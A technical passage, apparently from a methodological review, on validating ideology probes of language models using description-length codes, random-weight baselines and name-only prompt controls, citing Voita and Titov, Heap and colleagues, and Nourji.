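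For a probe with more coefficients than examples, the total codelength is still meaningful, but its split between the probe and the data is uninformative. Such a probe's final loss can be close to zero, so nearly all of the codelength is attributed to the probe.

### The variational code

The *variational code* includes the cost of the coefficients explicitly. The sender and receiver first agree on a distribution α over possible coefficients. The sender then finds a second distribution, β, that fits the labels, and minimises

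L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The KL term is the number of bits it takes to move from α to β, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the coefficients come from β. A coefficient that can vary widely without harming the predictions takes few bits to send, because the sender doesn't have to specify it precisely. Voita and Titov chose a version that also removes unneeded units from the probe, which shows how large a network each task requires.

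The online code needs only an ordinary probe trained several times, while the variational code needs a Bayesian probe and depends on the choice of α. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier found in 2018 that variational codes compressed image labels much less than online codes did. Voita and Titov got mostly similar results from the two codes and suspect that the earlier gap came from the variational method Blier and Ollivier used.

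### Control tasks that accuracy could not tell apart

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, in which the control task gives each word type one random tag. They used the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units that had shown low selectivity, and trained it on about 950,000 words. The uniform code for those words would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Online code, real task | Online code, control task |
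|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This layer gives each word the same vector in every sentence, which is enough to predict a random tag but not the real tag of a word like "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Measured by codelength, the order was reversed, with the random tags taking 1.75 times as many bits as the real ones. The probe could learn the random tags only word by word, while real tags follow patterns shared across words.

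The variational probes differed in the same way. Their training method removes unneeded units. At layer 0, it left 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real task, and 214 and 137 for the control task.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy at layer 0 ranked the real and control tasks in the wrong order eight times, while codelength never did. Layers 1 and 2 had such similar accuracies on the real task that changing the random seed could reverse their order, but their codelengths remained clearly different over five seeds.

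Like selectivity, the difference in length between the real and control codes depends on the activations. The control code gets longer from layer 0 to layer 2, presumably because word identity becomes harder to decode.

### Random weights

For their second baseline, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. These are their results for layer 1, with the word vectors alone in the last column:

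| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Online code, trained | Online code, random | Online code, word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 kbits | 294 kbits | 462 kbits |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 kbits | 1,081 kbits | 1,149 kbits |
| Dependency labels | 94.0% | 90.3% | 74 kbits | 106 kbits | 175 kbits |
| Type of named entity | 95.0% | 93.5% | 27 kbits | 35 kbits | 40 kbits |
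| Whether two phrases corefer | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 kbits | 65 kbits | 60 kbits |

With random weights, accuracy on named entities fell by only 1.5 points, but the code became 30 per cent longer. On parts of speech, accuracy fell by about two points and the code became 53 per cent longer. The differences in accuracy look small partly because the accuracies are near 100 per cent. The error rate on parts of speech roughly doubled, from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent, so a reader could have noticed the difference from the error rates alone.

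Compression can also exaggerate the difference between a trained network and a random one. On part-of-speech tagging, the trained network saves 270 kilobits compared with the word vectors alone, and the random one saves 168, or 62 per cent as much. But compression rises from 24.5 to 58.8 for the trained network and to 38.5 for the random one, an increase only 41 per cent as large. Voita and Titov conclude from compression that a random network gains at most half as much from context as a trained one. Because the two measures can differ this much, researchers should report the bits as well as the compression.

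The two codes do not always rank the trained and random networks in the same order. For coreference at layer 2, the online code is shorter for the trained network (55 against 65 kilobits), but the variational code is slightly shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8).

### A worked example with party labels

Suppose a researcher wants to transmit the parties of 552 lawmakers, half of them Democrats, using the activations of one attention head. The blocks end at 35, 69, 138, 276 and 552 people, which are the last five cut points in Voita and Titov's schedule. Their earlier ones, starting at 0.1 per cent of the data, would leave fewer than 20 people to train on. All the losses in this table are invented:

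| Lawmakers | Loss per label, true parties | Bits, true parties | Loss per label, shuffled parties | Bits, shuffled parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–35 | 1 (uniform code) | 35.0 | 1 (uniform code) | 35.0 |
| 36–69 | 0.60 | 20.4 | 1.05 | 35.7 |
| 70–138 | 0.45 | 31.1 | 1.05 | 72.5 |
| 139–276 | 0.35 | 48.3 | 1.05 | 144.9 |
| 277–552 | 0.30 | 82.8 | 1.05 | 289.8 |
| Total | | about 218 | | about 578 |

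Compression is 552/218, or about 2.5, with the true parties and 0.96 with shuffled parties. The shuffled loss exceeds 1 bit because a probe trained on noise still makes confident predictions, and a confident wrong prediction raises the loss more than a confident correct one lowers it.

If a probe trained on all 552 lawmakers had a loss of 0.25 bits per label (also an invented figure), the labels would account for 138 of the 218 bits and learning the probe would account for the other 80.

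### Unequal parties and the base-rate code

The uniform code is too generous a baseline when one party is much larger. If a share q of the lawmakers are Democrats, a code that uses only this share costs n·H(q) bits, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

For 552 people split 55 to 45, the base-rate codelength is 548 bits, so correcting for the base rate hardly matters. In a legislature of the same size split 80 to 20, it is 399 bits. A probe that had learned only which party was larger would reach a compression of almost 1.4 against the uniform code. Dividing the base-rate codelength by the probe's codelength removes this advantage.

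The receiver doesn't know q at the start. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives an estimate that the receiver can update after each label. If m₁ of the first m lawmakers were Democrats, the estimated probability that the next one is a Democrat is (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1). Encoding 552 labels this way takes about five bits more than it would if the receiver knew q in advance. The added ½ prevents either label from getting a probability of zero, which would make the code infinitely long if that label appeared.

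### Charging for the choice of head

Picking the head with the shortest code uses the labels, so the sender also has to tell the receiver which of the 1,024 heads was picked. This takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Choosing among seven ridge penalties adds 2.8 bits. In the worked example, these extra bits raise the codelength from 218 to about 230 bits and lower compression to 2.4.

Once the codelength includes the bits added for the search, it limits how much of the saving could be due to luck. No code can save k bits or more on more than one in 2ᵏ of the possible labellings, because there are too few short messages. If coin flips had assigned the parties, the chance of saving ten bits or more would be at most 1 in 1,024. The invented probe saves more than 300. This bound doesn't require shuffling the labels, but it assumes that they are independent of one another, which would not hold for tweets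 by the same author.

### Coding an ideology score

A score such as DW-NOMINATE is continuous, and an exact real number would take infinitely many bits to encode, so the researcher has to make the score discrete before measuring description length.

One option is to divide the scores into bins with equal numbers of lawmakers, so that the probe predicts a class. With four bins, the uniform code takes 2 bits per lawmaker. If the parties are the same size and don't overlap, party identifies the upper or lower half and saves exactly 1 bit. Any saving beyond that is evidence of ordering within the parties. With ten bins, party still saves 1 bit, but compression from party alone falls from 2 to about 1.4, so compression figures from different numbers of bins are not comparable. Binning also discards the order of the scores, because an ordinary classifier's loss depends only on the probability of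 the right bin. The loss for Susan Collins is the same whether the rest of the probability goes mostly to the neighbouring bin or mostly to the far end.

The alternative is to predict a bell curve. If the probe predicts a score of μ with standard deviation σ, and the researcher records scores to a precision of Δ, a true score of y costs about

log₂(σ√(2π)/Δ) + (y − μ)²/(2σ² ln 2)

bits. The researcher has to estimate σ from earlier blocks. Finer precision adds the same number of bits to every code, so it cancels out of the bits saved but not out of compression. A probe with an R² of 0.82 saves about −½ log₂(1 − 0.82) = 1.24 bits per lawmaker compared with one bell curve for everybody, before the cost of learning. With scores spread as widely as in a recent House, compression would be about 1.13 if Δ were 0.001 and 1.40 if it were 0.1. For continuous scores, the bits saved are the figure to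 report.

The savings still depend on the baseline curve. If party explains 90 per cent of the variance, as in the earlier estimate for recent Congresses, knowing party saves 1.66 bits per lawmaker over a single bell curve, more than the 1.24 bits saved by a probe as good as Kim and colleagues' best Llama head. But a single bell curve describes two separate parties badly. Against a baseline with one peak per party, knowing party can save only about 1 bit, so the other 0.66 bits come from the single curve's poor fit.

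To measure ordering within parties, the researcher can give the receiver everyone's party without counting it toward the code length, then count how many bits the activations save. A within-party correlation of 0.4 saves only about 0.13 bits per lawmaker, or 70 bits for 552 people. By a standard approximation, each coefficient that the data have to determine adds ½ log₂ n bits, here about 4.6, so 15 coefficients are enough to offset the saving. A probe with 128 coefficients could therefore fail to compress the scores even though the ordering is real. It would need a strong penalty or fewer dimensions.

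### Blocks, authors and probes

Small first blocks also need a penalty, because a linear probe on a 128-number head can fit the labels of 35 or 69 people perfectly. Without a penalty, logistic regression would push its predicted probabilities for the training labels toward 1, and one wrong prediction in the next block could add dozens of bits to the description length. The researcher has to choose the penalty using labels the receiver already has, or include the bits needed to send the choice in the description length. Stopping training when the loss on a separate development set stops falling raises the same issue, since the receiver would need those labels too.

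The order of the blocks can ruin a result. If a file lists all the Democrats first, the early probes are trained on only one party and assign the first Republicans a probability near zero. Shuffling the people prevents this, but with 552 people the codelength will still vary with the order. The researcher should average over several orders, report the spread, and use the same orders for the true and shuffled labels.

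Having many tweets by the same author causes a more serious error. Suppose 900 members wrote the 190,491 tweets in Tam's data (the number of members is invented). The uniform code would take 190,491 bits, but a list of the members' parties would take only 900. A probe that could recognise authors would learn each member's party once and then encode their later tweets in almost no bits, so compression could in principle exceed 200 without any information about ideology. Description length doesn't penalise this kind of memorising, because the list is a short description of the labels. The remedy, as in a grouped split, is to keep each author's tweets together, here in one block.

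Codelength depends on the probe family and the training method. Voita and Titov's result held across ten settings, but all ten used multilayer probes and hundreds of thousands of training words. When trained on a few hundred lawmakers, a linear and a multilayer probe may give quite different codelengths. Comparisons between layers, or between trained and random networks, should therefore keep the probe family and training method fixed.

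### Current practice and political labels

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* to test whether explanations that highlight important words in a prompt reveal if a model answered from the supplied text or from memory. They train a small two-layer network as the probe on the first 10 per cent of the data, then update it after every ten examples. They repeat this for ten random orderings of the data and report the average number of bits per example. The probe's inputs are importance scores for the highlighted words, but the same procedure works for activations.

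Voita and Titov retrain the probe for each block, but updating an existing probe takes less compute. Both methods are legitimate, because *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) allows any update method that uses only earlier data. For a linear probe of 552 lawmakers, retraining takes so little compute that a researcher could also use blocks of ten people, which would waste fewer bits on outdated probes.

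No published probe of political ideology appears to report a codelength. The nearest example is *EigenNoise* (Heidenreich and Williams, 2022), which compared trained word vectors with random vectors and with vectors calculated from word-frequency ranks. One of its tasks was to predict the stance of tweets, meaning whether a tweet supports or opposes something. On this task, all three types of vector had a codelength of 0.5 kilobits, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an accuracy of about 66 per cent. The dataset may have been too small to show a difference. On offensive language, the codelength was 6.7 kilobits for the trained vectors and 7.5 for the other two. None of these vectors came from a language model that reads whole sentences.

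Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, ran a larger test with a social label, gender. They used the online code on 396,347 biographies and found a compression of 23.47 in the last layer of BERT-base, or about 0.04 bits per person. Biographies usually call their subject "he" or "she", so this result may reflect little more than the wording. At a layer near the end of each network, the version with random weights compressed gender better than the trained one. The paper's printed formula for compression divides the online codelength by the uniform one, but values above 20 only make sense if the ratio is inverted, so readers should check its direction before comparing papers.

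The cross-validated AUC of Tam's probe, 0.935, allows a rough estimate of its loss and compression. If the two parties wrote equally many tweets, the probe's scores for each party formed bell curves of equal width, and its probabilities were accurate, the loss would be about 0.47 bits per tweet and compression about 2.1. The probe would then remove about half of the uncertainty about party, some of it perhaps by recognising authors.

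## Comparing with untrained and randomly initialised models

A probe of tweets could score well even if it recognises no authors and the language model has learned nothing about politics, because the activations still encode the words of each tweet. An untrained-model baseline measures how much of a score can arise this way by running the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

### What a network with random weights preserves

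A transformer with random weights gives each token a random vector and reuses it every time the token occurs. In 4,096 dimensions, two such vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that typically differs from zero by 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. A linear probe can therefore tell tokens apart even though their vectors carry no meaning.

Attention then mixes the vectors. A trained head may pick out one relevant earlier token. With random weights, the attention between two tokens depends on chance products of their vectors, and over many heads the result is a rough average of the text so far. The activation at the last token is then approximately

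h ≈ e_last + M · (1/n) Σⱼ eⱼ

where eⱼ is the vector of token j, n is the number of tokens and M is a random matrix. This ignores the feed-forward networks and treats attention as even, but it shows how a probe can exploit such an activation. With coefficients θ, the probe's output is

θ·h ≈ θ·e_last + (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ, where wⱼ = (Mᵀθ)·eⱼ

Every token adds a fixed amount to the prediction. Training the probe can set θ so that the tokens of a Republican slogan push the prediction one way and those of a Democratic slogan push it the other. The probe then learns which words each party uses, even though the language model is untrained.

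Some information about word order also survives. By the second layer, each token's vector contains a mixture of the tokens before it, and position encodings make attention depend on the distance between tokens. Further layers scramble the vectors but need not destroy the information in them. If W is an invertible matrix, a probe with coefficients θ on x makes the same predictions as a probe with coefficients (W⁻¹)ᵀθ on Wx. The non-linear steps lose some information, and a ridge penalty can make some of what remains harder to recover.

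### Random encoders before large language models

Early studies of grammar showed how well random networks can score. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They trained some LSTMs to predict words, translate sentences or reproduce them, and left others at their random starting weights. Their probes had one hidden layer and predicted either parts of speech or supertags, which are 1,327 detailed labels for a word's grammatical role.

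This table gives accuracies in per cent for the first layer of an untrained LSTM and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The last column shows the accuracy of giving each word its most common label.

| Task | Labelled data used | Untrained | Trained | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
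| Parts of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 85.4 | 93.0 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 60.9 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all the labelled data, the trained network appears to beat the untrained one by only three points on part-of-speech tagging. With 1 per cent of the data, about 400 sentences, the gap is 20 points. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained network were recovering the neighbouring words and memorising which tag went with which combination, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from an activation, and the untrained LSTMs beat every trained one. They also report that Alexis Conneau and colleagues found untrained encoders better than many trained ones at several tasks, including predicting which words a sentence contains.

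Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, combined trained word vectors into sentence vectors with three kinds of random encoder: a single random matrix, a random LSTM and an echo state network (a recurrent network in which the influence of earlier words fades). Across ten tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase detection, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs. It averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train but used older word vectors.

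They then probed the sentence vectors for specific properties, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Property | Random matrix | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which word the sentence contains | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
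| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |

The random encoders did best on tasks that depend on which words occur. They generally did worse on tasks that depend on word order, although the echo state network detected swapped adjacent words more often than InferSent did. Predicting a tweet's party label probably resembles the first kind of task.

The number of dimensions also affects accuracy. When Wieting and Kiela classified questions by type, 300-dimensional word vectors gave an accuracy of 81.5 per cent, and expanding them to 4,096 dimensions with a random matrix raised it to 88.8 per cent. They recommend comparing a trained encoder only with random encoders that have the same number of dimensions. A randomly initialised copy of the same transformer meets this condition.

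### Which weights to randomise

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared several options on Pythia, a family of open language models. Each option answers a different question about a probe's score:

| Version of the model | What it keeps from the trained model | What a higher trained score reflects |
|---|---|---|
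| All weights redrawn | Mean and variance of each weight matrix | Training as a whole |
| All weights redrawn except the token embeddings | The same, plus the trained token vectors | What the layers add to the token vectors |
| Weights from before the first training step | Architecture and starting weights | Training as a whole, including changes in the scale of the weights |
| Trained weights, with new noise for every token | Everything except the identity of the tokens | Information that depends on which tokens occur |

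Whether a baseline keeps the trained embeddings matters greatly for names. Trained embeddings may place "Susan" near "Karen", so a probe can apply what it learns from one name to the other. Random embeddings make the two names no more similar than any other two tokens. A baseline that keeps the trained embeddings is also only partly untrained, so a high score on it may reflect political associations that the model learned for single tokens.

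The scale of the weights affects how sharply attention focuses and how much each layer adds to the residual stream. Heap and colleagues found that models whose weights were redrawn to match the trained weights' mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than models with the original starting weights did, and they suspect that scale is the reason. Researchers can also redraw weights this way for any open model, but they can use the starting weights only if the developer published them, as Pythia's did. A paper should also specify whether the normalisation layers kept their trained gains.

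The version with new noise for every token is a useful check on the pipeline because it removes the words but keeps the length of the text. If a probe of tweets still gets an AUC above 0.5, either length predicts party or information has leaked between the training and test data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests other baselines, including randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained checkpoint and applying a random rotation to the activations. The rotation would be useless for a ridge probe retrained on the same layer, because it preserves all the distances and angles between activations and so leaves the probe's predictions unchanged.

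### Running the comparison

Once the researcher has chosen what to randomise, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw a set of random weights from a new seed.
2. Run the same prompts through the random network, with the same tokenizer and chat format, and read the same layers and tokens.
3. Repeat the whole probing procedure with the same splits, penalties and search over heads or layers.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with several seeds.
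5. Report the trained score next to the mean and range of the untrained ones.

Step 3 has to include the search, because no head in a random network corresponds to Llama's best head for ideology.

If the prompts differ only in a name, a random network's activations at the last token may hardly vary from person to person. A penalty of λ = 1 could then make the predictions nearly constant and the baseline look worse than it is. The researcher can rescale each activation dimension to unit variance on the training fold, for both the trained and untrained models, and search over λ again.

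Each seed requires a new run of the language model, so this baseline takes more compute than shuffling labels. The amount is trivial for 552 lawmaker prompts and larger but manageable for tweets. Tam's last-token vectors take up about 50 gigabytes across all layers, so layer 18 alone needs about 1.6 gigabytes per seed. A researcher could also use a sample of the tweets, provided that the trained model's probe uses the same sample.

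The p-value formula for shuffled labels works here too, with random networks in place of shuffles. With twenty seeds, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This p-value accounts for variation between random networks but treats the lawmakers or tweets as fixed. To estimate how the difference would vary with other people, the researcher should resample lawmakers or authors and recompute both scores each time.

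### Interpretability methods tested on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that analyses of language models produce similar false discoveries, and it tests three kinds of linear probe against 100 randomised networks each.

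One probe predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from BERT's average activation over each text. The probe clearly beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but its results did not differ significantly from those on the random networks at any layer. At a 5 per cent threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat each trained layer. But the test used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a difference.

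When probed for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the token vectors and survives passing through random layers.

The experiment with place names is the closest to the lawmaker prompts. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160M, averaged over the tokens of each name. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end of the network they were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The difference in R² is more informative than that figure, because the standard deviation measures the spread between random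 networks, which can be tiny.

Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, the networks that Tam used to break the partisan direction into features. They trained one on each version of Pythia and had a large Llama model describe what each of 100 features responds to. They scored the descriptions by how well the Llama model could use them to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the trained and randomised versions had similar scores, while the version with noise for every token scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher.

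The features differed between the trained and randomised models. In one fully randomised model, a feature responded to the token "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. Another responded to "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature and found that features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained model, but not in those of the randomised models.

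They also cite earlier studies in which trained models clearly beat random ones, one on chess games and one on a single-layer transformer, so the overlap does not always occur. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares this method with random baselines.

### What the difference between the scores means

The difference between the trained and untrained models' scores estimates how much training the model improved the probe's ability to recover the label, for one type of probe, one layer and one amount of training data. A large difference means that the architecture and input tokens alone don't fully explain the trained model's score, but it doesn't show whether the probe is detecting ideology or simple partisan association.

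A small difference between trained and untrained models is harder to interpret, because a probe can reach the same score on both by using different information. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6 per cent on the trained layer and 96.3 on the untrained one. On the control task, where the tags were random, it reached 65.2 per cent on the trained layer and 75.7 on the untrained one. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on something else to predict the real tags. The similar part-of-speech scores therefore don't show that the layer had learned almost nothing about grammar. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, the probe scored 84.5 per cent on the trained layer and 79.9 on the untrained one.

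A trained network can score below an untrained one. The LSTMs that Zhang and Bowman trained to reproduce their input scored at most 93.1 per cent on part-of-speech tagging, slightly less than the untrained ones. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's codelengths for gender showed a similar reversal. Training can remove details of the input that a random network passes on, or make them harder for a probe to read.

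When the untrained model scores high, the researcher should make the task harder for a probe that only looks up words. They can train the probe on 1 per cent of the examples, test it on unseen authors, or have it rank politicians within their party. If the trained model still scores as well under these conditions and the untrained model does not, the trained model has learned something that the original comparison did not show.

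### What to expect for lawmaker prompts

With the prompts of Kim and colleagues, a probe on a fully random network can connect a held-out lawmaker with the training data only through shared tokens. If most of the Mikes in the training half are Republicans, the probe can predict that a new Mike is too. It can do the same with common surnames and with the pieces into which the tokenizer splits rare ones. The number of tokens in the name also affects the average, whatever the tokens are.

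These clues are weak, and the probe can learn which name tokens matter from only the 276 lawmakers in the training half. The best head in a random network should therefore score little above the 0.15 that Kim and colleagues found with permuted labels. A score near 0.85 from random weights would point to an error in the procedure.

Keeping the trained embeddings could raise the baseline considerably, as the experiment with place names suggests. A probe could then use information about gender or ethnicity in the token embeddings, and the embedding of a well-known surname that forms a single token may also encode a partisan association. The trained model's improvement over this baseline would reflect what its layers add, such as combining "Mike" and "Lee" to identify a particular senator.

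Kim and colleagues and Nourji report only controls that keep the trained weights, but the probes transfer from lawmakers to news outlets, which already provides some of the evidence that an untrained baseline would. In a fully random network, nothing connects the tokens of "Fox News" with those of Republican senators, so a probe could hardly transfer. Both data sets had real labels, and the link between them must come from training.

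### What to expect for tweets

Tweets give a probe on a random network much more usable signal, because partisan words recur across authors. In a tweet of 50 tokens, each token contributes only about a fiftieth of the average that reaches the last position, but a probe with about 152,000 training tweets can learn from weak signals. The probe could also learn to recognise authors from their habitual words, so both the trained and the untrained model need a split grouped by author.

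Tam reports no score from an untrained Llama, so the share of the 0.945 that comes from words alone is unknown. *EigenNoise* gives a reason to expect a substantial share, because its random word vectors predicted the stance of tweets about as well as trained ones.

Suppose random weights gave an AUC of 0.88 at layer 18 with a grouped split, and trained weights gave 0.92 (both numbers are invented). The probe could then get most of its ability to separate the parties from the wording alone. If the untrained score were 0.60, there would be much stronger evidence that the model had learned a partisan representation. Repeating both probes with 15,000 and 1,500 training tweets would show whether the trained model makes party easier to learn, even if the scores are close with the full data.

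The partisan features that Tam found need the same comparison. Tam describes features such as the one for voting rights as recognisable talking points, not just statistics of word use. But a feature that responded to a single Democratic hashtag would also have only Democratic tweets as its top tweets. A researcher could train the same autoencoder on a random-weight Llama, count how many of its strongest features belong to one party, and check how many words the top tweets for each feature share.

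### Why early layers are no substitute

Tam's probes scored between 0.53 and 0.70 in layers 0 to 4, between 0.67 and 0.89 in layers 5 to 13, and above 0.92 from layer 14 on. Tam concludes that the earliest layers capture little beyond surface cues. Using their scores as a baseline would need no extra experiment, but crediting any improvement over them to a learned representation may be a mistake.

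The early scores are low partly because the probe reads only the last token. Before any attention, that token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the tweet, and if the tweet ends in a link, the token may be a meaningless fragment of a web address. An AUC of 0.53 at layer 0 therefore shows how little of the tweet has reached the last position, and the words of the whole tweet may be far more informative. The next few layers can bring in earlier tokens, but their attention is trained and may favour nearby ones. By layer 18, a random network has mixed information across tokens many times, so a probe there could easily score higher than one at layer 4 of the trained model.

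The rise across layers is ambiguous for the same reason. Tam interprets it as an abstract political representation forming in layers 5 to 13, but some of it may come from information about partisan words reaching the last token. Layers can also differ without any training. Zhang and Bowman found that the upper layers of untrained LSTMs held relatively more information about distant words, and that parts of speech were easier to read from the first layer than from the second, as in most of their trained models. Plotting the trained and untrained scores together for every layer would show how much of the rise depends on training.

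Early layers make a better baseline if the researcher averages the activations over all the tokens in a tweet. At layer 0, this average combines the trained vectors of all the words before any information has passed between them, like the embeddings in the place-name experiment. The difference between a probe's score on this average and its score on the same average at a later layer estimates what the layers add to the words. This baseline still doesn't replace an untrained model, because the word vectors come from training.

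## Testing how much comes from names and wording

A network with random weights cannot link a name to a voting record, but a trained one may do so whenever the name appears, even if the prompt has nothing to do with politics. In an April 2026 Brown University thesis, Nourji tested for this by asking language models to spell politicians' names backwards.

### Probes for Congress and the European Parliament

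Nourji probed Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the last of which is from the Chinese company Alibaba. Like Kim and colleagues, Nourji trained a separate ridge probe for each attention head. The probes read each head at the last token of the prompt.

The US data covered four Congresses, each with 540 to 552 members. The European data covered 695 members of the fifth European Parliament, who came from 15 countries and sat from 1999 to 2004. The political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland had already applied the NOMINATE method to that parliament's votes, and their first dimension runs from left to right. For the European prompts, Nourji changed only the name of the institution and the year. The best heads reached these Spearman correlations:

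| Politicians and prompt | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress (2019–2021) | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 106th Congress (1999–2001) | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 107th Congress (2001–2003) | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.798 |
| 108th Congress (2003–2005) | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.809 |
| Fifth European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| 116th Congress, spelling task | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

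The three older Congresses sat at about the same time as the European Parliament, so the age of the data doesn't explain the lower European scores. Nourji suggests that the models have seen less English text about European politicians, and that the European left-right dimension may not match the American one. The European probes also generalised less well. The best Llama-2 head scored 0.133 lower on held-out politicians than on training politicians for the European Parliament, and 0.023 lower for the 116th Congress.

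Even the European scores may partly reflect the politicians' names. A surname often reveals nationality, and if some national delegations leaned further left than others, a probe could predict part of the ranking from nationality alone. Nourji ran no name-only control for European politicians and recommends separate analyses by country.

### Spelling a name backwards

For the name-only control, Nourji kept the members of the 116th Congress and their real ideology scores, but prompted the model to reverse the characters in the politician's name and output only the result. The correlation for the best heads fell by 0.08 in Llama-2, 0.20 in Llama-3.1 and 0.14 in Qwen, so most of it remained without any political request.

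A head that encoded only party would typically score about 0.75, and the best of 1,024 such heads could reach about 0.785 by luck, so party alone could explain all three name-only scores. The scores with the political prompt are higher, which may be because a political request brings out differences within parties that a spelling task does not, or only because it makes party easier to decode. Within-party correlations under both prompts would distinguish these explanations, but Nourji does not report them.

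The two prompts also differ in ways unrelated to politics. The political prompt contains the name twice, the second time just before "said that", where the probe takes its input. The spelling prompt contains the name once, followed by another instruction, and at its last token the model must also prepare the first letter of its answer. Either difference could lower the probe's score, so the drop does not measure the effect of political framing alone. A closer control would keep the original sentence and change only its topic, for example by asking for the same person's recipe and ending with the same words. Using several topics would show how much the score depends on the choice of task.

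A name-only score can be high because the model recognises the person, or because the probe relies on parts of names that several lawmakers share, such as first names that are more common in one party. Training a classifier only on the spelling of the names gives an estimate of how much these shared parts contribute.

Researchers can also recombine names by pairing one lawmaker's first name with another's surname. If the probe's predictions for these names still follow the scores of the lawmakers who supplied the parts, the probe does not need to recognise a whole person. Rare surnames are unsuitable because they nearly identify someone by themselves. Researchers also have to check that the new names do not match real politicians by accident. For instance, swapping the surnames of Susan Collins and Mike Lee produces Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican who entered the House in 2023.

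### Comparing the rankings of heads

Nourji also ranked the heads by how well they predicted ideology in each condition, and calculated the correlations between these rankings.

| Conditions compared | Correlation of head rankings |
|---|---|
| 116th Congress and the three earlier Congresses | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| 116th Congress and European Parliament | 0.85 (Llama-2), 0.92 (Llama-3.1), 0.88 (Qwen) |
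| Spelling task and the political prompts | 0.48 to 0.62 |
| Runs with shuffled labels | below 0.25 |

Nourji concludes that the models have a partly shared structure for ideology in the two legislatures, and that some of this structure depends on who the politicians are. The comparison with shuffled labels shows that the similarity depends on real ideology scores, but a high correlation can arise in at least three ways without a shared political scale.

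Depth in the network is one factor that, on its own, makes the rankings of heads similar across conditions. Heads in the earliest layers have had little chance to gather information about the name by the last token, so they should score poorly in every condition, while heads in the middle layers score well. A stricter comparison would calculate the correlation between conditions among the heads of each layer and then average over layers.

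Prompt wording may also account for some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.62. The US and European prompts share a template that the spelling prompt does not use, and a different sentence can change which heads contribute at the last token.

Finally, the best heads may encode information about people in general. A researcher could train probes to predict each lawmaker's year of birth and rank the heads again. If that ranking resembled the ideology ranking as closely as the European ranking does, there would be little reason to call the shared heads political.

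### Recalling a person or using a general scale

These results leave two possible explanations for why a lawmaker probe succeeds. The model may have stored facts about Mike Lee, such as his party, allies and reputation, which it retrieves when it reads his name. The probe then uses whichever of these facts best predicts his votes. Or the model may have a left-right scale that applies to anyone, and it places Lee near one end.

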